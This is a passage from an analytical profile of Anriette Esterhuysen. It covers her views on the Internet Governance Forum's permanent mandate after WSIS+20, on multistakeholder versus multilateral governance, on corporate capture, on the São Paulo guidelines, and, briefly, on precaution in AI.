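The IGF's second ten-year mandate ended in 2025, and its future was to be decided at WSIS+20, the General Assembly's twenty-year review of WSIS. Esterhuysen took part in the public debate before the review. At a June session of former chairs, she credited civil society with widening the IGF's agenda to include human rights and digital inequality. Digital Watch's *IGF Retrospective* (2025) also reports her saying that civil society had been the smallest group of participants in recent years. The IGF's figures for 2020 to 2022 show it was the largest, at 32% to 39%, so either she meant later meetings or the summary is wrong.

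At the WSIS Forum in July, she warned against turning the IGF into a body that issues formal recommendations. Once you call something a recommendation, she said, people ask "who's accountable for implementing them?" She thought negotiating such texts could weaken the open debate that was the IGF's strength, according to Digital Watch's *Celebrating 20 Years of Multistakeholder Engagement* (2025).

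Member states made the IGF a permanent forum of the UN in December 2025. Their resolution keeps the secretariat in the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs and calls for stable funding and enough staff. Some developing countries had wanted a separate forum for governments alone. The compromise was a dialogue among governments inside the IGF, with everyone else taking part.

The Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* welcomes the result as a success for its campaign. The Internet Governance Project, an American research group, had wanted to end WSIS and make the IGF independent of the UN. Its *WSIS20 the UN swallows the IGF* (2025) asks whether the UN will now become more open or the IGF more like the rest of the UN. Even so, it calls the dialogue among governments "not a bad idea", provided governments bring their positions back to the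 other participants. That seems the right test, and the first few meetings under the new mandate should make it possible to apply.

### "Beyond permanence"

Esterhuysen now consults for APC as its senior advisor on internet governance. An undated biography from the International Institute of Communications also lists her on the governing bodies of four organisations, including South Africa's tertiary education network and the IGF Support Association, which has donated to the IGF. Jennifer Chung chairs the MAG for 2026, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Secretary-General Renews 2026 Internet Governance Forum Multistakeholder Advisory Group Membership*.

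Esterhuysen's fullest recent statement on the IGF is *Beyond permanence* (Cassa and Esterhuysen, 2026), a paper she wrote with Concettina Cassa, a former MAG member who coordinates Italy's national forum. It draws on a webinar that a MAG working group held on 2 April. Cassa and Esterhuysen argue that a permanent mandate could simply preserve the IGF's weaknesses, and they group their remedies under four headings.

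Integration means connecting the parts of the IGF. There are now more than 180 national and regional forums, but they work largely separately from the global meeting. Under the proposal, they would choose themes in advance, the secretariat would combine their contributions, and the global agenda would have to reflect the result. The proposal also includes a pilot of "NRI Labs" at the 2026 meeting, where the forums would compare how they had handled a practical problem.

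The paper argues that to be relevant, the IGF must reach people who have never heard of it. It proposes giving a large part of the programme to a field such as banking or health and letting specialists from that field set the questions. It also recommends fewer themes like "Internet for all" and more on militarisation, taxation and surveillance.

Their section on impact is the most critical of current practice. The IGF selects its messages overnight from extracts that workshop organisers submit, a process the authors consider inadequate for influencing other institutions. They propose that the MAG follow one or two policy questions for two or three years and write short briefs for officials who are about to make a decision. The IGF could then ask those officials whether they had read and used the briefs. At the webinar, Jordan Carter, of Australia's domain name body, suggested that the IGF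 try a session on age limits for social media.

On identity, they want the IGF to remain open and free of negotiation but have stronger management. The MAG would plan several years ahead, an independent review would examine how MAG members are chosen, and the secretariat would gain a senior manager and more policy staff.

The paper allows the briefs to contain recommendations, which raises again the objection Esterhuysen made in 2025. It also allows a brief to set competing views side by side without claiming consensus, which avoids most of the negotiation she feared. It only partly settles who would be accountable for carrying out a recommendation, since it assigns responsibility for delivering the briefs but not for acting on them.

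Speakers at the webinar also disagreed on points the plan depends on. Craig Stanley-Adamson, of the British government, wanted clearer outcomes but no formal recommendations, and defended voluntary funding. Mona Gaballa, of the Internet Society, wanted more predictable funding. The paper supports her position on funding but does not estimate what its proposals would cost, though most of them would give the secretariat more work.

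The MAG's turnover is another difficulty. If a third of the members leave each year, few of those who choose a three-year theme will still be there when it ends. Longer terms would help, but they would make it harder to bring in new people quickly, and bringing in new people was one of Esterhuysen's aims as chair. CircleID's *A constitutional moment for the IGF*, written while governments were still negotiating, called for a dedicated review of the forum in 2026. Such a review would be a sensible place to decide how long terms should be.

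## How does she think the internet and AI should be governed?

Esterhuysen wants companies, civil society and engineers to help shape internet policy, but she does not think they should always share in the final decision. She sees a large role for governments. At the IGF's 2015 meeting in Brazil, according to APC (2015), she called the internet a global public resource and said it needed rules to stay open, because without them powerful actors would be free to privatise or fragment it. She thought governments and businesses could draw the necessary principles from human rights standards that states had already agreed.

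Her fullest statement is her 2024 essay for GISWatch, in which she takes a fairly gloomy view of the twenty years since WSIS. More governments and civil society groups now follow internet policy, and in many more forums, but she finds it very difficult to say that global communications governance has become democratic. Governments disagree about the term itself. For many governments in the global South, "democratic" means that states decide on an equal footing and everyone else offers input. North American and Western European governments mostly avoid the word and say "multistakeholder" instead.

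Civil society groups in the South often need northern governments' support against censorship and internet shutdowns at home, but in the same negotiation they may side with their own governments against the North on trade or development.

### Taking part and taking the decision

Esterhuysen argues that people use "multistakeholder" too loosely, because taking part in a debate is different from making the decision. When a parliament drafts a law that internet companies will have to obey, she writes, lawmakers should hear from the companies, partly to learn where they will have to force compliance. Civil society can advise on human rights, small businesses on the market, and researchers on how similar laws have worked elsewhere. The authority in charge then publishes a draft that takes account of this advice, and everyone can comment again, but the lawmakers make the decision.

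At the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's domain names, the participants make the decisions themselves. In the parliamentary case, a company gets a hearing but no veto. Esterhuysen accepts both arrangements, for different purposes. The parliamentary arrangement is much easier to defend than giving Google and Malawi an equal vote.

She sets six conditions for a multistakeholder process to deepen democracy, including the following four. Its organisers must design and run it well, because calling a process multistakeholder does not guarantee that it will be democratic. They must confront differences in power, because a process that plays them down can do more harm than good to democratic debate. They should not force a consensus, because an open record of who disagrees is often one of the most useful results. They must also match the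 method to the task, since a parliament and ICANN, for example, need different methods.

Her fifth condition is to avoid "multistakeholder groupism", a term Avri Doria, a veteran of these processes, uses for sorting people into fixed groups regardless of their interests. A small internet provider, for example, may have more in common with a consumer group than with Google. Her sixth condition is to give each group some time to meet alone, which particularly helps civil society because its members differ so much.

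The IGF partly conflicts with the fifth condition, because the UN draws the members of the MAG, which Esterhuysen chaired, from the same four groups every year. The first condition makes it hard to say what would count as evidence against the approach itself. If good design is what makes a process democratic, a supporter can blame any failure on bad design.

One of her examples is the Local Networks initiative, which APC runs with Rhizomatica to help communities build and manage their own connections. It brought regulators and operators together with engineers, researchers, feminists and community organisations. Esterhuysen believes this mixture improved both the policies and the networks, though she does not name a regulation that changed because of it.

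The other example is content moderation, the rules by which social media platforms remove or restrict posts. Activists who deal directly with the platforms can see where a company's business model limits its commitment to human rights. They can also judge whether a government that complains about harmful content really wants to restrict speech. Under the older approach, officials and companies would settle the matter between themselves. Esterhuysen says the knowledge and contacts are worth having even when civil society does not get the outcome it wants. That is reasonable, but they would hardly justify years of meetings if civil society never got that outcome.

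She is most confident about national policy. At a public hearing on the cost of mobile data, for instance, people from poor communities could confront the operators in front of regulators and journalists. The same regulators might later support licences for community networks.

### Do large companies capture the process?

Esterhuysen concedes that, in the UN system, nominal support for the multistakeholder approach has tended to give corporations more influence and civil society less. Multinational companies can afford staff who follow UN agencies full time and lawyers who analyse each draft. Civil society groups increasingly get observer status at most. The UN gives them sessions where they read out statements one after another, but governments do not attend. The UN's shortage of money adds to the risk of corporate influence because it makes private funding more attractive.

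Her critics regard this as the normal result of the approach. Many of them work with IT for Change, an Indian non-profit, or with the Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of civil society groups that includes IT for Change. In *Global Digital Compact*, Anita Gurumurthy, IT for Change's executive director, and Nandini Chami, her deputy, write that the IGF's style of multistakeholderism "has produced a legitimacy crisis", because words like "inclusion" and "participation" now help powerful actors avoid democratic accountability. In a 2024 statement that APC published, the Forum condemned the "abominable capture of the digital commons and markets by Big Tech".

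An earlier dispute was over a privately funded high-level body planned by the UN Secretary-General. In March 2021, Parminder circulated an open letter in *Big Tech governing Big Tech* (2021) asking him to drop the plans for the body, which the organisers expected large companies to dominate. More than 170 groups supported the letter, according to IT for Change's *Over 170 Civil Society Groups Worldwide Oppose Plans*. The Secretary-General went on to create the IGF's Leadership Panel, but it has no power to make policy, so the organisers' worst fears did not come true.

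*Rescuing Our Common Agenda from the Post Democratic Abyss*, published on the website Bot Populi, makes a broader attack. It cites the Alliance for Affordable Internet, in which Google, Microsoft and Facebook worked with public agencies, as a project that put market interests first. Its evidence is mainly who took part, which is suggestive but does not show how the alliance affected the price of access.

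Chami makes a more careful case in the Bot Populi interview *Claiming the Zone of Productive Discomfort*. She wants civil society to take part, but objects to "all stakeholders having an equal footing in the room". She says it is no longer clear who represents whom. She values the IGF as a place for dialogue, but asks how dialogue leads to rules. She also thinks it is unreasonable to settle human rights, security and data policy by the method engineers developed for managing the internet's names and addresses.

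These critics are also Esterhuysen's allies. IT for Change was a partner in GISWatch's *WSIS+20* (2024), which contains her essay, and Gurumurthy wrote its preface with Valeria Betancourt, who leads APC's policy work. The three women ran a session at that year's WSIS Forum. According to APC's *WSIS+20* (2024), they asked the audience whether they agreed that civil society had more influence than twenty years earlier. In February 2025 APC and IT for Change brought the Global Digital Justice Forum together in Johannesburg to plan for the WSIS+20 review.

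In her essay, Esterhuysen calls capture "a real risk", but says governments listened to large companies "long before any notion of civil society participation was conceivable". She says they might now listen to civil society too. She thinks companies do the most damage to social justice when they deal with governments directly, and suggests that more open processes that include smaller firms could expose some of those dealings.

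This is a good answer to anyone who expects companies to lose their influence once governments negotiate alone. Chami herself says that corporate power entered the Tobacco Convention, a treaty process between governments, "under other hats" such as philanthropy. But the reply does not show that multistakeholder meetings don't strengthen companies, and Esterhuysen has already conceded that at the UN they often do. She also observes that companies' participation rises and falls with the appetite for regulation in global forums. If so, they presumably expect to gain something by attending when new rules are likely.

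The critics also want stakeholders to be involved. In December 2025 the Global Digital Justice Forum and IT for Change urged governments to return to the WSIS wording, under which internet management should be multilateral, with the full involvement of stakeholders "in their respective roles and responsibilities". Chami wants states to make public policy after proper consultation, which is close to how Esterhuysen describes lawmaking. They disagree about what the UN needs. Chami wants a permanent process for writing global rules on subjects such as data and AI, while Esterhuysen puts more weight on applying existing norms and improving how governments consult. At present the critics have the stronger case about the UN, but Esterhuysen's is stronger at national level, where a community group is more likely to get an answer from a regulator.

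### The exchange with the Internet Governance Project

In July 2025 Esterhuysen had a friendlier argument with people who want less UN involvement. The Internet Governance Project (IGP), led by the American scholar Milton Mueller, had advised the UN on what the first draft of the WSIS+20 outcome should contain. Two days after IGP published its advice, Esterhuysen (2025) replied point by point on a mailing list, in *IGP comment on WSIS+20*. She supported much of it, "perhaps even most, but not all".

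IGP and Esterhuysen differed first on priorities. IGP called the IGF's lack of a permanent mandate a critical challenge. Esterhuysen agreed that it was a huge one, but considered the failure to finance digital inclusion even greater. At a WSIS session earlier that month, according to Digital Watch's summary, she had pointed out that only 37% of Africa had internet access. On financing, she is close to her critics on the other side. In June, IT for Change and Global Digital Justice Forum (2025) had called for a tax on internet corporations to help pay for public digital infrastructure in the South.

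IGP wanted to reduce what it called "unilateral UN control" of the IGF. It proposed that the IGF take over supervision of its own mandate from the General Assembly, leaving a UN commission to advise. Esterhuysen replied that the MAG, the host country, the secretariat and the organisers of the work between meetings all have a say. She also thought the UN's name gave governments a reason to join national and regional forums, many of which would otherwise die, "even if slowly". She feared that the IGF would become just another conference if it lost its connection to WSIS.

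"Unilateral" is too strong a word for a forum whose participants propose most of its sessions. But the UN appoints the MAG and administers the trust fund, so IGP had a point about who holds the formal powers. Esterhuysen's claim about national forums is plausible and could be tested by asking officials why they attend, but she offers no such evidence in her reply.

She was more clearly right about money. IGP wanted the IGF to get half its funding from outside the UN within three years. Esterhuysen pointed out that UN bodies already contributed far less than half, so the target made little sense. She said many people instead wanted more predictable funding from the UN.

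IGP wanted the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to organise talks on norms for digital policy, but Esterhuysen preferred a stronger IGF working with specialised agencies, such as the UN's human rights office and UNESCO. She argued that these agencies had already produced many norms and that the remaining task was to consolidate them into a framework of principles. She added that human rights law, for all its faults, was "a hell of a lot better than having no accountability framework at all".

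Many developing countries use the WSIS phrase "enhanced cooperation" when they seek a more equal say for governments in internet policy. IGP called the phrase obsolete, arguing that it had been a diplomatic euphemism for a dispute over American control of the root of the domain name system, the top-level directory on which internet names depend. The United States gave up that control in 2016. Esterhuysen agreed that this had settled one part of the dispute, but said many developing countries still felt they had less influence over internet policy in general. That seems right, since the transfer did not give them more say over platforms, data or trade.

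She sympathizes with these governments but does not accept all their proposals. In the 2024 essay she notes that some of them, including South Africa's, support the multistakeholder approach at home but want governments alone to decide internationally. She has long argued that the multistakeholder approach is compatible with cooperation among governments, and in 2015 she rejected the idea that including other groups undermines such cooperation.

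Esterhuysen and IGP had a narrower disagreement over digital sovereignty, a state's claim to control data, services and technology within its territory. IGP warned that such policies fragment the digital economy, and asked the UN to reject frameworks "that undermine global interoperability and economic development". Esterhuysen opposed "blanket rejection" and said the response should depend on the issue and the context. IGP's sentence can be read as rejecting only the harmful frameworks, in which case their positions were close. She wanted a digital economy whose benefits reach all countries more equally, but gave no example of a sovereignty measure she would support, so it is hard to know which measures she would accept.

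IGP also wanted freedom of expression to be "non-negotiable". Esterhuysen asked whether that ruled out any measures against hate speech or online harm. She agreed that governments use talk of "integrity" to justify repression, but thought it was as much of a problem that platforms make money from false and extremist content. She and IGP both wanted to stop governments from using vague appeals to ethics to weaken rights. She proposed that the WSIS text on ethics refer explicitly to human rights law, which would give governments a standard to meet when they restrict speech, though they would still argue about how to apply it to particular posts.

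### The São Paulo guidelines

Esterhuysen wants to address poor consultation at the UN by changing how governments negotiate. In *The WSIS+20 Review*, an article adapted from a statement that APC gave in Geneva on 9 April 2025, she and Betancourt argue that the review should follow the 2024 São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines, which set out steps for running an inclusive process. The guidelines build on the declaration of NETmundial, a 2014 meeting on internet governance. Esterhuysen recommended that declaration to governments in 2015.

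They single out three of the steps. Step six is open dialogue among the participants. A consultation fails this test, they write, if each organisation gets two minutes to speak and most governments are out of the room. In step eight, the organisers adapt the draft in light of the comments and report which ones they used and why. Under step eleven, decision-makers set up ways to carry out the decision and can be held to account for their promises.

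Step eight would probably make the most difference, because outsiders could easily check whether governments had followed it. For example, if negotiators rejected the proposed tax on internet corporations, they would have to say so and give a reason. Readers could also compare the comments from companies and civil society with the changes in each draft. They still would not see what a company had told a minister in private, so step eight would only partly address the objection about capture.

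Betancourt and Esterhuysen had seen the problem themselves. At a UN commission's negotiations in Geneva that April, people from outside government had registered but did not receive the text under discussion. When civil society complained, the secretariat emailed it to those in the room who gave an address. The fix was easy, but it depended on somebody noticing and on the secretariat's goodwill. Betancourt and Esterhuysen want the rules for taking part to be clear from the start.

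They contrast this with the original summit, where in 2003 governments sometimes threw civil society out of the room but also let outsiders comment on the latest draft at every plenary session. They argue that the multistakeholder approach can work only if multilateral governance improves, so they are not trying to replace talks between governments. Esterhuysen's critics should find this part of her thinking the easiest to accept. Gurumurthy sat on the high-level committee of NETmundial+10, the 2024 meeting that produced the guidelines, and the Global Digital Justice Forum endorsed the meeting's warning about unequal power among participants.

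The review did add an informal group of stakeholders to advise the two diplomats in charge. Chami saw it as a useful link to people outside government, but warned that asking it to build consensus could reinforce already dominant views. Esterhuysen's third condition, that a process should not force agreement, concerns the same danger.

### Artificial intelligence

Esterhuysen has written very little about AI. In the 2024 essay she says it is "not at the top of this author's priorities", and calls it an old issue that attracts concern because it shows how short-sighted people have been about new technology. Her greatest priority is care for the planet and the livelihoods of its people and other creatures. She objects to trying to solve the problems of unsustainable growth with more unsustainable growth.

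She wants innovators to apply the precautionary principle, which broadly means guarding against serious harm without waiting for full proof that it will occur. She wants them to assess a technology's effects on society, human rights and the environment before they release it. This would affect AI companies considerably, because at present a company can often release a product first and leave others to discover the damage.

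The essay does not explain who would carry out these assessments or who could stop a release. The second question is difficult for her general approach. Many kinds of people could contribute to an assessment, but somebody would need the authority to refuse permission, and for most products that would have to be a government. Esterhuysen accepts that top-down regulation is sometimes necessary, but she also says that relying on states alone will not be enough, and is impossible where they lack the will or capacity to act.

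Her more recent work has added little about AI. Other people led the AI sessions at AfriSIG in 2025. Her Aspen Digital biography mentions her work on internet governance and cybersecurity, but not any views on AI.

The coalition that APC helped bring together in Johannesburg has gone much further. In July 2026 CIPESA (2026), an African technology policy organisation, published a joint statement by the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance. The statement too invokes the precautionary principle, and it calls for a worldwide moratorium on AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights, including social scoring and AI-driven autonomous weapons. It also proposes a publicly funded network of AI research centres to give developing countries access to computing power. The statement does not name Esterhuysen, and her agreement with it on precaution doesn't show that she supports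 the rest.

She does not appear to have published anything on catastrophic risks from AI or on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.
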